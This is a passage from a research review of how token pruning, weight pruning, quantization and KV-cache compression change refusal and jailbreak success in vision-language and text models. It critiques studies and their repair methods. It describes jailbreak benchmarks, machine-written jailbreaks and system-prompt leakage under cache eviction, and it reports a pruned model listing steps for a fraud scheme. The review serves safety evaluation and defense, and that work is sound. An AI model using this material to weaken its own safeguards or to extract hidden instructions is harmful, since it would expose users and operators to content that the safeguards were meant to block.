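In the most direct test, Wang and colleagues changed how concentrated the attention was without changing which tokens TRIM kept. They divided the visual tokens' attention scores by a temperature τ before converting them to weights. If two tokens have scores of 2 and 0, for example, τ = 1 gives them 88% and 12% of the attention, and τ = 1.9 gives them 74% and 26%. As τ fell from 1.9 to 1.0, the setting for ordinary TRIM, attack success on MM-SafetyBench rose from 58% to 65%.

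This is good evidence that concentrated attention contributes to the problem, but weaker evidence that capability plays no part. Accuracy on ScienceQA varied between 60% and 69% over the same range, and ordinary TRIM scores 69%, so at least one of the flatter settings must have lowered accuracy by about nine points. Some of the added safety may have come from the model understanding the image less well.

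They then deliberately removed parts of the image. Removing the foreground lowered attack success from 59.4% to 50.0% and ScienceQA accuracy from 69.6% to 65.3%. Removing the background raised attack success to 65.9% and left accuracy nearly unchanged at 69.5%. Both background figures equal TRIM's scores to two decimal places, so the background test may well be the TRIM run under another description. In that case, only the foreground result is new evidence.

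The third test compared the methods by attention entropy, which measures how widely attention spreads. The full model's entropy of 3.39 equals that of attention spread evenly over about 30 visual tokens, and TRIM's 2.31 corresponds to about 10. Random pruning scored 3.20 and the six selective methods scored between 2.21 and 2.79. Overall, the versions with lower entropy had higher attack success. Among the six selective methods, however, entropy predicted attack success poorly, since FasterVLM had the highest attack success of all and the second-highest entropy, 2.74.

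### Repairing the pruned model

Wang and colleagues built a repair on this explanation, which they call safety-aware pruning. It runs while the model answers and needs no training.

1. It finds likely harmful tokens among the 144 that survived. Each token's score is the average attention it receives from the instruction, multiplied by one minus its cosine similarity to a "safe" vector. The safe vector comes from running an instruction such as "Please answer this question safely and accurately" through the model. The ten highest-scoring tokens become the targets.
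2. It swaps the 14 or so least important surviving tokens for randomly chosen ones that the pruning method had discarded. The number of tokens stays the same.
3. It cuts the attention on each target by 60% and divides the amount removed equally among the restored tokens. If the ten targets held 30% of the visual attention, they would keep 12%, and the other 18% would go to the restored background.

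This lowered average attack success to between 44.8% and 50.2% across five pruning methods, compared with 54.0% for the full model. Average capability changed little, ranging from a relative loss of 2.1% with FitPrune to a relative gain of 1.6% with HiPrune, but MM-Vet scores fell by more than two points with three of the methods. Latency with TRIM rose from 55.9 to 57.2 milliseconds. LlavaGuard, an external safety filter, achieved similar safety but took 160 milliseconds, longer than the unpruned model.

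With TRIM on MM-SafetyBench, most of the repair's benefit came from cutting attention on the targets. Attack success was 65.9% before the repair. Restoring background tokens alone lowered it to 63.9%, cutting attention on the targets alone lowered it to 53.6%, and doing both lowered it to 52.8%. The small gain from restoring background tokens suggests that their loss was not the main problem, although the repair restores only a small part of what TRIM removed. The repair's success does not confirm the explanation, because suppressing suspicious tokens might make an unpruned model safer too.

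The repair's effect depends on how it is implemented. Averaging the attention heads before the adjustment, instead of adjusting each head separately, left attack success at 67.3%, worse than with no repair. Targeting 30 tokens instead of 10 lowered attack success to 47.4% but also lowered MMBench accuracy from 67.3% to 59.0%.

The reduction in attack success of "up to 62%" described in the abstract is a fall of 61.7 percentage points, from 72.0% to 10.3%, for FasterVLM on MM-SafetyBench. It comes from an extended version that applies the same steps to the text tokens of the user's instruction. The version that adjusts only visual tokens lowered attack success by 17.5 points, to 54.6%. The larger reduction is hard to interpret because Wang and colleagues give no capability scores for the extended version, and suppressing words in a request could easily make a model misunderstand or decline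 harmless requests.

### Models trained to use few tokens

In two other models in the study, extreme compression appears to improve safety. LLaVA-Mini, which uses a single visual token, had an average attack success rate of 32.0%, with capability equal to the full LLaVA-1.5. MQT-LLaVA, compressed by 99.3% to about four tokens, had a rate of 46.8%. Wang and colleagues attribute these results to the learned queries, which blend harmful and benign content instead of discarding the benign part.

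However, neither model is a compressed copy of LLaVA-1.5. Zhang and colleagues trained LLaVA-Mini's language model together with its compression module. They also added a network that merges information from all 576 visual tokens into the question's text tokens before compression, so the image reaches the language model through the question's tokens as well as through the single remaining visual token. The release they link to has Llama 3.1 8B in its name, while LLaVA-1.5 uses Vicuna. If Wang and colleagues tested that release, LLaVA-Mini and LLaVA-1.5 also differ in the language model that writes the refusals.

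MQT-LLaVA is a closer match. In *Matryoshka Query Transformer for Large Vision-Language Models*, Hu, Dou and colleagues (2024) used the same vision encoder and Vicuna v1.5 language model as LLaVA-1.5, but replaced the projector with a query transformer and fine-tuned the language model for two epochs. With four visual tokens, however, MQT-LLaVA is also a weaker model. It averaged 50.8 over 11 ordinary benchmarks, compared with 59.4 with 256 tokens and 59.2 for LLaVA-1.5. Wang and colleagues likewise measured a seven-point loss of capability.

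MQT-LLaVA would allow a cleaner experiment. Hu and colleagues randomly varied the number of visual tokens during training, so the model can run with anything from 2 to 256 tokens on the same weights. Comparing its attack success at 256, 64 and 4 tokens would separate the effect of compression from the effect of training, but Wang and colleagues give a result for only one setting.

### Pruning as a defense

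Gu and colleagues observe that adding an image often gets a language model to do what it would refuse in text. They suspect that some visual tokens are unlike anything the language model learned to handle, and that these tokens disrupt its safety behavior. Their method, OOD-VTP (out-of-distribution visual token pruning), is designed to remove them.

At a chosen layer, the method scores each visual token by the highest attention it receives from any text token in the last half of the text, then drops the visual tokens with the lowest scores. Strong attention from one of these text tokens is therefore enough to keep a visual token. Suppose three text tokens give visual token A attention of 0, 0 and 0.06, and give visual token B 0.03 each. A scores 0.06 and B scores 0.03, so the method drops B first, even though B receives more attention in total.

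Gu and colleagues acknowledge that low attention is only a proxy for being out of distribution. In a separate check, they found that the dropped tokens also had lower cosine similarity to the text tokens. Dropping the most attended tokens rather than the least attended damaged safety, and random pruning fell in between.

They chose the layer by trying all 84 combinations of Qwen2.5-VL's 28 layers and three pruning rates (25%, 50% and 75%) on a validation set from each benchmark, then used the best combination on the test set. The table shows the percentage of Qwen2.5-VL's replies that contained a refusal phrase. SafeBench here is the FigStep question set that Wang and colleagues also used.

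| Version | SafeBench | HADES | MM-SafetyBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 19.0 | 8.5 | 33.7 | 20.4 |
| FastV | 0.0 | 29.8 | 38.2 | 22.7 |
| PDrop | 4.5 | 20.2 | 38.6 | 21.1 |
| Average pooling | 16.3 | 8.1 | 34.9 | 19.8 |
| VTW | 5.3 | 26.4 | 33.8 | 21.8 |
| OOD-VTP | 31.5 | 30.0 | 39.5 | 33.7 |

OOD-VTP raised refusal on all three benchmarks, by 13.3 points on average. On LLaVA-OneVision the average rose by 9.0 points, from 15.5% to 24.4%. The pruned Qwen2.5-VL scored 2,302 on MME, a benchmark of general ability, against 2,295 for the full model. But its score on OCRBench, a set of 1,000 questions about text in images, fell from 861 to 753. With milder pruning, at a rate of 25%, the OCRBench score was 855 and refusal on SafeBench was still 25.5%, so the gain in refusal does not depend on making the printed request unreadable.

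The averages for the other methods are misleading because they hide large, opposite changes on individual benchmarks. FastV's average rose by only 2.3 points, but its refusal rate fell from 19.0% to zero on SafeBench and rose from 8.5% to 29.8% on HADES. PDrop and VTW show the same pattern. A developer who tested FastV on only one of these benchmarks would conclude either that it improves safety or that it removes refusal entirely, depending on the benchmark.

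The layer search makes the gains from OOD-VTP look somewhat larger than a user could expect. The best layer for Qwen2.5-VL was 13 on SafeBench, 2 on HADES and 11 on MM-SafetyBench, and a user can't know in advance which benchmark an attack will resemble. When Gu and colleagues fixed the layer at 14, refusal on SafeBench still reached 30.5%, but on MM-SafetyBench it rose only from 33.7% to 35.6%. They report no fixed-layer result for HADES, where the effective layers were 1 to 12. On LLaVA-OneVision, using layer 14 raised refusal from 16.4% to 26.4% on SafeBench and from 23.3% to 25.2% on MM-SafetyBench.

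The validation and test data may also overlap. Gu and colleagues describe a 3:7 split, but their LLaVA-OneVision rates on SafeBench and HADES correspond to whole numbers of prompts out of 500 and 750, the full sizes of those sets. The prompts used to choose the layer may therefore be among those used to measure the gain.

Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2025) had already used token removal as a defense in *SafePTR*. They first looked for the layers that were vulnerable to harmful input. When they removed the part of the input that carried the attack from just two to four consecutive layers, attack success fell from 67.3% to 4.2%. In LLaVA-1.5, the vulnerable layers were 7 and 8. Their defense adds a safety instruction to the prompt, drops the 10% of tokens least similar to that instruction at those two layers, and then restores the dropped tokens so that later layers can use them.

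On LLaVA-1.5, attack success fell from 51.0% to 1.6% on FigStep and from 52.3% to 1.2% on six categories of MM-SafetyBench. The MM-Vet score rose slightly, from 30.3 to 32.3. Without the restoration step, attack success was still below 4% on both benchmarks, but the MM-Vet score fell to 24.5. The results were similar on MiniGPT-4 and DeepSeek-VL2.

Chen and colleagues attribute jailbreaks to less than 1% of the tokens, but their ablation doesn't fit this well. Dropping 2.5% of the tokens reduced attack success on FigStep only to 39.4%, while dropping 5% reduced it to 4.2%. Either the method often misses the harmful tokens or more of them matter. Part of the gain may also come from the added instruction, which tells the model to reply "I am sorry" to harmful content. The ablation does not isolate the instruction's effect, because the scores with no pruning are identical to those of the original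 model. AdaShield, a defense that relies on such instructions, alone reduced FigStep attack success to 13.0%.

SafePTR does not save time, since each answer on LLaVA-1.5 took 3.67 seconds with it and 3.52 without it. Like the extended repair by Wang and colleagues, it removes text tokens as well as visual ones, and both methods achieved their very large reductions with both kinds removed. The two studies share several authors, so their agreement that a few harmful tokens drive jailbreaks is not independent confirmation. Chen and colleagues also found that some background tokens differed strongly from the safety instruction, which complicates the later account that foregrounds are harmful and backgrounds are benign.

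*Dynamic Token Reweighting for Robust Vision-Language Models* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) selects visual tokens by their effect on refusal. It computes a refusal direction as the difference between the model's average activations on 32 harmful and 32 harmless text prompts, as earlier work did for text-only models. For each new image, the method adjusts a weight between 0 and 1 on every visual token to move the model's activations toward refusal while keeping them close to their original values. It then deletes the tokens with the lowest weights. In a test on 100 jailbreaks from HADES and 100 ordinary questions from MM-Vet, reweighting could move the jailbreaks much further toward refusal than the ordinary questions. The defense needs this difference because it should leave harmless requests mostly unchanged.

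### What could reconcile the results

The two studies partly agree on FigStep, the only question set they both used. Attack success rose under all five ordinary methods for which Wang and colleagues give separate figures. In the table from Gu and colleagues, every ordinary method lowered Qwen2.5-VL's refusal rate, although average pooling lowered it by less than three percentage points. Gu and colleagues tested DART separately, and it lowered the rate from 19.0% to 11.0%. The results for LLaVA-OneVision were less consistent. PDrop lowered its refusal rate from 16.4% to zero and VTW lowered it to 7.4%, but FastV and average pooling raised it slightly.

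The results on MM-SafetyBench do conflict. Every selective method raised attack success on LLaVA-1.5 by at least 6.5 points, while on Qwen2.5-VL no method lowered the refusal rate and two ordinary methods raised it by about five points.

The strongest evidence is about which layer of the model the pruning happens in. FastV ordinarily drops tokens after the second layer, ranking them by the attention they receive from the last text token (*Rescuing Your Pruning*, 2026). When Gu and colleagues moved FastV to layers 13 to 17 of Qwen2.5-VL, the refusal rate on SafeBench rose from zero to 29.5%. OOD-VTP reached 32.5% in the same comparison. Both methods drop the tokens that the text attends to least, so the layer accounts for nearly all of the difference between OOD-VTP and FastV's usual setting on this benchmark.

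FastV's refusal rate of zero may be due to a fault in how it was adapted to Qwen2.5-VL. The study's token counts suggest that the standard version of FastV dropped only a quarter of the visual tokens, since two layers with 576 tokens and 26 layers with 432 give exactly the reported total of 12,384. After this mild pruning, the model could still read text in images, scoring 799 on OCRBench compared with 753 under OOD-VTP, so it is surprising that it never refused.

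The depth of pruning could matter because text tokens absorb information from the image in the early layers. Zhang and colleagues found that removing all visual tokens from the early layers of LLaVA-1.5 destroyed its understanding of images, while removing them from the later layers had little effect. By layer 13, the text tokens may therefore already contain the content of a harmful image. Pruning there could remove the image's disruptive influence and leave something close to a harmful text request, which the model can refuse. An example from Gu and colleagues fits this account. At a pruning rate of 75%, the model refused to explain how to make counterfeit certificates, so it had clearly processed the request.

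By contrast, TRIM reduced LLaVA-1.5's computation by 75%, the same as its pruning rate, which is possible only if it removes the tokens at or near the start. But depth can't be the whole explanation, because the best layer for HADES was layer 2.

According to *When Token Pruning is Worse than Random*, the information in visual tokens fades and disappears by some intermediate layer, after which selecting tokens carefully works about as well as selecting them at random. Which layer this is depends on the model and the task's visual demands. This may be why the effective layers differ between benchmarks, although the study measured ordinary tasks.

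**Model.** Even without pruning, an image can affect refusal differently in different models. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused 90.7% of harmful text requests without an image but 76.9% with a harmful image. Qwen3-VL-2B refused 85.6% without an image and 88 to 99% with any image, even a blank one. Pruning visual tokens could therefore increase refusal in the first model and reduce it in the second. This would fit the gains on Qwen2.5-VL, but nobody has run the pruning test on both models.

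The rule for choosing tokens clearly matters on LLaVA-1.5, where random pruning left attack success unchanged and six rules designed to preserve capability raised it. Rules designed for safety, such as SafePTR's, lowered it. OOD-VTP doesn't fit neatly into this pattern. Much like the question-guided methods, it keeps the tokens that the user's words attend to, yet it improved refusal. The same kind of rule may help or hurt safety depending on the layer.

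Gu and colleagues measured refusal, while Wang and colleagues measured compliance. Garbled or irrelevant replies lower both rates, so they would make pruning look safer in Wang and colleagues' tests and less safe in Gu and colleagues' tests. The headline results were the opposite, so the difference in metrics can't explain the disagreement.

The choice of refusal metric does affect individual results. Gu and colleagues' other score, the harmless output rate (HOR), counts only replies that GPT-5-mini judges to decline or redirect the request, not replies that are harmless for some other reason. On HADES, VTW raised Qwen2.5-VL's rate of refusal phrases from 8.5% to 26.4% but lowered its HOR from 60.8% to 45.4%. In a check on 100 replies, GPT-5-mini agreed with human labels 96% of the time and the phrase count agreed 89% of the time, so the drop in refusals is the more credible result. FastV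 also improves HOR on HADES, but by 11.9 points, compared with 21.3 for refusal phrases.

### Newer models

No independent group appears to have repeated either study on a model from 2026. The pruning results for Qwen3.5 described earlier concern speed and ordinary performance. LLaVA-1.5 represents current models poorly because it complies with about half of the jailbreak prompts before any pruning. A model with stronger safety training might be more stable under pruning, but it also refuses more prompts to begin with, so pruning could eliminate more refusals.

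The effects on safety in video models are even less certain. Cao and colleagues suspect that models for long videos also overlook harmful content, but they left this for future work.

The most useful next experiment would run one early method, such as TRIM, and one middle-layer method, such as OOD-VTP, on LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL and a current model. It would use the same prompts and judge throughout and count how many individual replies changed in each direction.

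## Before-and-after tests of pruned and 4-bit weights in vision-language models

Weight pruning and quantization change the weights that produce refusals, and the change applies to every request, with or without an image. Two studies measured refusal in vision-language models before and after such a change. Li, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Safety Realignment*, set half the weights in six models to zero. Elluru and colleagues pruned LLaVA-1.6-13B at several levels and also rounded its weights to 4 bits. Both studies found that compression made models less safe, but only one model in the first study became much less safe while keeping nearly all its capability, and the second study's 4-bit result is weak.

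### Six models with half their weights removed

The six models have between 7 and 11 billion weights. Li and colleagues pruned only the language model within each, which holds 85% to 96% of each model's weights. To decide which weights to remove, they used 128 harmless instructions with harmless images (100 for Llama-3.2-Vision), so requests that a model should refuse did not influence the choice.

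The safety test used 500 harmful requests from the 2024 SafeBench (not the FigStep question set of the same name) and 468 from the Ch³Ef benchmark. Llama Guard 3 Vision, a safety classifier, labeled each reply safe or unsafe. Capability is the average score on MMBench, which asks multiple-choice questions about images, and DocVQA, which asks about scanned documents.

Most of the tests used Wanda, which scores a weight by its size and its typical input. On Qwen2.5-VL, Li and colleagues also tried SNIP and SparseGPT. SNIP multiplies each weight by the gradient of the model's loss to estimate how much the loss would change if the weight were zero. SparseGPT also accounts for whether other inputs carry similar information, so it treats a weight with a largely redundant input as easy to remove. All figures are percentages.

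| Model and method | Attack success, full | Attack success, pruned | Capability, full | Capability, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, SNIP | 1.9 | 6.4 | 90.8 | 88.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, Wanda | 1.9 | 14.5 | 90.8 | 88.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, SparseGPT | 1.9 | 3.1 | 90.8 | 87.3 |
| Qwen2-VL, Wanda | 6.8 | 22.2 | 85.9 | 76.1 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision, Wanda | 2.7 | 9.0 | 76.4 | 67.4 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3, Wanda | 12.9 | 17.7 | 75.9 | 70.7 |
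| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral, Wanda | 14.7 | 17.6 | 70.2 | 65.2 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna, Wanda | 15.3 | 18.1 | 71.1 | 65.0 |

Qwen2.5-VL pruned with Wanda is the clearest case of differential degradation. Its unsafe-reply rates correspond to 18 of 968 replies before pruning and 139 after, while capability fell by 2.2 points. That loss slightly exceeds a two-point tolerance, as does the 2.02-point loss with SNIP. Both cases would count as differential degradation with a tolerance of three points.

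The other five models lost between 5.0 and 9.8 points of capability, which is general damage that an operator would have noticed by checking ordinary performance. In LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral and LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna, the rise in attack success is also less than two standard errors if the prompts are independent, so it could be due to chance.

Within Qwen2.5-VL, capability loss was a poor guide to safety loss, so general damage does not explain the pattern. SparseGPT reduced capability more than Wanda did but produced only 30 unsafe replies, which is hard to distinguish from the original model's 18. Li and colleagues also tested a structured form of Wanda that keeps exactly two of every four weights, a pattern that some hardware can run faster. It lowered capability by 6.7 points, three times as much as ordinary Wanda, yet attack success was about the same, at 13.9%.

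It is unclear why SparseGPT did so much better. The original SparseGPT method adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for the ones it removes, which might preserve refusal, but it did not preserve capability better here. Each result also comes from a single random seed, which probably determined the calibration examples, so the gap between the methods might shrink with other seeds.

In Qwen2-VL, 40% pruning raised attack success from 6.8% to 10.7% and lowered capability from 85.9% to 82.8%. At 60% pruning, attack success reached 27.1% and capability fell to 48.2%. Neither safety nor capability declined alone at any pruning level.

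In one example, when asked how to create a fake investment opportunity, the full Qwen2.5-VL model declined and offered advice on legitimate investing. The pruned model also called the scheme illegal and unethical, but then listed steps for carrying it out. A judge that checked only for disapproving language would have missed the change.

### Restoring a few weights

Li and colleagues suspected that pruning had deleted weights that matter for refusal but little for ordinary answers, as work on sparse safety regions in text-only models would suggest. Their repair restores some of these weights.

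1. It silences each attention head in turn by multiplying its matrices by a number close to zero, and measures how far the model's internal activations on harmful prompts shift. The heads that cause the largest shifts become the targets. In LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral, the best setting used 4 of 1,024 heads.
2. Within those heads, it ranks every weight twice, once by its importance for refusing harmful requests and once by its importance for ordinary answers.
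3. It restores pruned weights that rank high for refusal and not too low for ordinary answers.

If Sˢ(q) is the top share q of weights for safety and Sᵘ(p) the top share p for ordinary use, the restored set is

S = (Sˢ(q) ∩ Sᵘ(p_max)) − Sᵘ(p)

At 50% pruning, p is 0.5 because pruning keeps the half of the weights that rank highest for ordinary use. With q = 0.35 and p_max = 0.7, a weight 60% of the way down that ranking is restored if it is in the top 35% for refusal. A weight 80% of the way down is past the p_max cutoff, so it stays at zero however much it matters for refusal.

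In Qwen2.5-VL pruned with Wanda, the repair restored only about two of every million deleted weights, roughly 6,500 in total. Attack success fell from 14.5% to 11.0%, recovering 27% of the lost safety, but the repaired model was still almost six times as likely as the original to give an unsafe reply. Capability did not change. Across the other models, the recovered share ranged from 15% in LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3 to 104% in LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral. LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral had lost little safety to begin with, so its 104% recovery amounts to about 29 fewer unsafe replies out of 968.

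Part of the gain may come from tuning, since the main result for LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral, an attack success rate of 14.57%, uses the best repair setting. Other settings left the rate between 14.98% and 16.55%. The study also doesn't compare the repair with restoring the same number of randomly chosen weights, which would show whether the choice of weights matters.

The evidence that some weights actively harm safety is thin. Li and colleagues draw this conclusion partly because restoring whole heads worked slightly worse than restoring selected weights. On SafeBench, the results were 9.4% for whole heads and 9.0% for selected weights in Qwen2.5-VL, and 9.4% and 9.2% in LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3. These are differences of two replies and one reply out of 500. The ranking of heads has a related weakness because it uses only harmful prompts, so a head that matters for every kind of input also scores high.

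One result suggests that a low capability score does not always mean lost ability. The repair raised Qwen2-VL's capability score at 60% pruning from 48.2% to 63.4%. It involves so few weights that it is unlikely to have restored that much knowledge, so the pruned model may have been giving some correct answers in a form that the benchmarks marked wrong.

### Incoherent replies that look like safety

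Llama Guard classifies replies as safe or unsafe, with no separate category for nonsense. Elluru and colleagues included one in their scoring. Their benchmark, VLMSafe-420, has 420 harmful inputs in 38 categories, each matched with a benign one. In 226 pairs, only the text changes, for example from asking for a description of an object to asking how to build the weapon shown. In 150 pairs, the question is neutral and only the image changes. The other 44 put harmful text inside the image.

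For each harmful input, the judge model classifies the reply by whether it is a refusal and whether it is coherent. A coherent refusal counts as genuine, an incoherent refusal counts as a failure, and every other reply counts as compliance. The table shows the results for LLaVA-1.6-13B in percent.

| Version | Genuine refusal | Incoherent failure | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 39.0 | 0.0 | 61.0 |
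| Wanda, 10% pruned | 37.0 | 1.4 | 61.6 |
| Wanda, 20% pruned | 35.6 | 2.1 | 62.3 |
| Wanda, 30% pruned | 31.7 | 3.8 | 64.4 |
| Wanda, 50% pruned | 22.0 | 22.0 | 56.1 |
| NF4, 4 bits | 33.9 | 1.9 | 64.2 |

At 50% pruning, the model gave barely half as many proper refusals as before. Even with incoherent replies excluded, the share of refusals fell from 39% to 28%, so the model lost more than fluency. Counting only compliant replies would make the pruned model look safer than the original, since compliance fell from 61.0% to 56.1%. Using a keyword judge that accepted incoherent refusals as real ones would also make it look safer, since the measured refusal rate would rise from 39% to 44%.

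The damage grew slowly up to 30% pruning and then jumped. *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026) reports a similar contrast in text-only models, where error accumulated smoothly under quantization but not under pruning. Li and colleagues also cite Hasan and colleagues (2024), who found that mild pruning made text-only models safer, but LLaVA showed no such improvement even at 10% pruning.

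The full model's compliance rate of 61% seems very high next to the 15% attack success that Li and colleagues measured on LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna, a smaller model from the same family (LLaVA-1.6 is another name for LLaVA-NeXT). Much of the gap probably comes from the scoring. When the question is neutral and only the image is harmful, LLaVA usually describes the image, which the three-way scoring counts as compliance. Llama Guard could well label the same description safe. Similarly, nine of the ten models in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* refused fewer than 26% of benign questions about harmful images. A fall in VLMSafe-420's refusal rate therefore combines more help with harmful requests and more descriptions of unpleasant pictures.

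The 4-bit result is less certain than the pruning result. If each rate was measured on 420 independent prompts, the fall in genuine refusal from 39.0% to 33.9% with 4-bit weights is about 1.5 standard errors, while the fall to 22.0% at 50% pruning is more than five. In the ICML 2026 version of their paper, Elluru and colleagues conclude that pruning and quantization both degrade genuine refusal, in distinct ways. One small decline in one model is not enough to support that conclusion for quantization.

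The samples may also be smaller than the benchmark. Most of the percentages for the compressed versions do not match whole numbers of replies out of 420. The percentages for the full model and for 10% and 20% pruning all fit counts out of 146, and those for 50% pruning fit counts out of 41. The percentages could instead be averages over several runs. But if the samples were that small, even the fall to 22.0% is only a little over two standard errors.

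The study also cannot show whether compression degrades safety and capability by different amounts, because it reports no capability scores alongside the refusal rates. It also omits refusal rates for the benign inputs, which would show whether a compressed model had stopped distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

### Why removing the "safety" components did no special harm

Elluru and colleagues also looked for the parts of LLaVA that produce refusals, mainly using activation patching. They ran the model on a benign input and saved every component's activations. Then they ran it on the matching harmful input, replaced one component's activations with the saved ones, and measured how far the balance shifted between refusal words such as "Sorry" and compliance words such as "Sure". The projector, which passes the image to the language model, had the largest effect, with a score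 of 0.46. The attention blocks in layers 13 and 14 had the next largest, at 0.44 each.

The projector processes only the image, so patching it cannot change anything in the 226 pairs where both items use the same image. It probably ranks first because all the image information that reaches the language model passes through it, not because it determines whether the model refuses.

A second method converted each layer's activations into word probabilities to track the decision to refuse. On harmful inputs, the probability of a refusal word was 0.05% at layer 12, 1.4% at layer 16 and 19.6% at layer 37. On benign inputs, it stayed below 2.5% throughout. The refusal therefore seems to develop gradually from the middle layers onward.

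If the high-scoring components were essential to refusal, pruning them should do more damage than pruning others. Elluru and colleagues pruned different groups of components by 50%.

| Components pruned | Genuine refusal | Incoherent failure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0% | 0.0% |
| Projector only | 35.8% | 1.0% |
| The 30 with the highest patching scores | 32.5% | 2.1% |
| 30 at random, average of ten draws | 32.6% | 2.2% |
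| The other 51 | 27.7% | 12.6% |

The 30 supposed safety components mattered no more than 30 random ones. This comparison is imperfect because a random draw of 30 from the 81 components includes about 11 of the high-scoring ones, but the last row supports the same conclusion. Pruning the 30 high-scoring components lowered genuine refusal by 6.5 points and pruning the other 51 lowered it by 11.3, about 0.22 points per component in both cases. Pruning the projector alone lowered it by 3.2 points, far more than that average, but a difference this small could be chance.

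Elluru and colleagues take this to mean that refusal depends on a pathway spread across the middle layers, which survives damage to selected parts but not damage everywhere at once. The method of removal may also explain part of the result. Patching replaces a component's entire output, while Wanda keeps the highest-scoring half of its weights, so a pruned component may still function mostly as before. The result doesn't rule out small sets of safety weights like those found in text-only models, since each component here is a whole block with millions of weights.

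Elluru and colleagues compared the features inside full and compressed models by training a crosscoder, a network that describes the activations of both models with one shared set of features. Pruning left the same components in use but weakened many features and changed their direction. Quantization changed which components mattered, but the features that survived kept their direction better. This may be why the two methods fail differently, but the link to refusal is indirect because the features came from questions about the color and size of objects, and the researchers compressed the parts of the model that process images.

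### How little is known about 4-bit models

The NF4 row for LLaVA-1.6-13B reports what appears to be the only published before-and-after test of refusal in a vision-language model with 4-bit weights. Kundu, Bhiwandiwalla and colleagues (2025), in *LVLM-Compress-Bench*, tested LLaVA models for toxic language and stereotypes in replies to ordinary prompts about pictures of people. Toxicity stayed close to the full model's with 4-bit weights but diverged from it at lower precision. None of the prompts asked for anything harmful, so the study didn't test refusal. Rehman and Shafique measured hallucination instead. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared a 4-bit Qwen2.5-VL-7B with a different, much smaller model, so it can't separate the effect of rounding from other differences between the models.

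In *Bigger or Cheaper?* (2026), one of these neighboring studies, quantizing a model with two billion weights left its accuracy about the same but changed its behavior. The share of replies in the two-line format that the prompt asked for fell from 99% to 64%, and the model's internal confidence became a worse guide to whether its answer was right. It is unknown whether quantization disturbs refusal as easily as formatting.

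4-bit models are easy to obtain. Red Hat (2025), a software company, released ready-made quantized versions of Pixtral, Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL, and reported that they kept about 98% of the original accuracy on vision tasks at 4 bits. Pruning Qwen2.5-VL with Wanda preserved a similar share of its capability, 97.6%, but increased attack success more than sevenfold. Rounding and pruning are different operations, so this result doesn't show that the 4-bit versions are unsafe, but their accuracy figure can't rule it out.

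Researchers have studied text-only models far more, and the results suggest that findings from LLaVA may not generalize. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, 4-bit rounding lowered Llama-3.2-3B's rate of compliance with jailbreak prompts by 10.3 points, whereas LLaVA's rate shifted slightly in the opposite direction.

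## Before-and-after tests of attention and cache approximation

Three shortcuts reduce the memory or computation a language model needs to attend to earlier tokens. Cache shortening deletes entries from the key-value cache, cache quantization rounds them, and sparse attention typically keeps them but reads only some at each step.

The safety tests of these shortcuts all used text-only models, and the results vary widely. Rounding the cache to 4 bits removed 0.8% of one model's refusals and 90% of another's. Deleting cache entries doubled attack success in one study, but in another it mostly changed how models worded their refusals.

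### How a rule discards earlier tokens

SnapKV, a common shortening rule, works in four steps:

1. The model reads the whole prompt and stores a key and a value for each token.
2. In each attention head, the rule measures how much attention the last few tokens of the prompt pay to every earlier token.
3. It keeps those last few tokens and the earlier tokens with the highest scores, and deletes the other entries.
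4. The model writes its reply from the entries that remain.

Among other rules, H2O scores each token by the total attention it has received so far, and K-Norm scores it by the size of its key vector. StreamingLLM keeps only the first few tokens and the most recent ones, regardless of their content.

A system prompt, the operator's standing instructions at the start of a conversation, is vulnerable to deletion because it is far from the user's question and may get little attention from it. The harmful part of a request can also be deleted. *AnchorKV* (Ni and Lao, 2026) reports that an earlier study, *RobustKV*, found that the harmful words in a successful jailbreak tend to attract less attention than the surrounding text. Deleting those words could stop the model from recognizing the request as harmful, or from knowing what the user wants.

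It also matters when a method drops tokens. With SnapKV, the remaining tokens already contain information from the deleted ones, and the model has usually chosen the first token of its reply before the deletion. FastKV, the method that Ni and Lao tested, drops tokens while the model is still reading the prompt. All tokens pass through the early layers, but only a fraction continue beyond a chosen layer, so even the first token of the reply depends on a reduced prompt.

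### Losing one instruction and keeping another

Chen, Geh and colleagues (2025), in *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression*, tested five rules for shortening the cache on two text-only models, Llama3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B. Each system prompt contained a defense, which told the model not to disclose its instructions, and a directive, which set a requirement for the reply that software could check. The researchers compressed only the cached system prompt. They then either made an ordinary request or asked the model to repeat its instructions, and measured how much of the directive's text appeared in the reply.

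With little compression, the models rarely leaked the directive. As compression increased, leakage rose sharply while the models followed the directive almost as well as before. At the highest compression levels, leakage fell again because too little of the text remained to reveal.

The cause was partly the order of the instructions. Suppose a 90-token defense comes before a 60-token directive, and StreamingLLM keeps only the first 4 and last 71 entries. It then keeps the whole directive but only 15 tokens of the defense. When Chen, Geh and colleagues put the directive first, cache eviction harmed the directive instead. Order was not the only cause, because K-Norm deleted similar shares of both instructions and still leaked, so it must have deleted tokens that mattered.

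They tried two repairs, one that protects the key words of the defense from deletion and one that keeps the same fraction of each instruction, which would be 45 and 30 tokens in the example. On a score that weights directive accuracy and leakage equally, keeping equal fractions improved StreamingLLM on Llama3 by 0.22. It improved H2O on the same model by only 0.006, less than the reported variation of 0.013.

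The study did not measure refusal of harmful requests. Cache compression can affect a rule in the system prompt because the rule exists only in the cache, but it does not change the model's weights, which store the general refusal behavior learned in training. The leakage result therefore applies most directly to operators who rely on written safety instructions.

### Attack success under FastKV

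Ni and Lao tested trained refusal in one text-only model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used AdvPrompter, a language model trained to write jailbreaks, on harmful requests from AdvBench. When FastKV kept 25% of the tokens, average attack success over ten random seeds rose from 44.0% to 50.6% for jailbreaks written using Llama itself, and from 29.9% to 63.2% for those written using another model, Mistral-NeMo.

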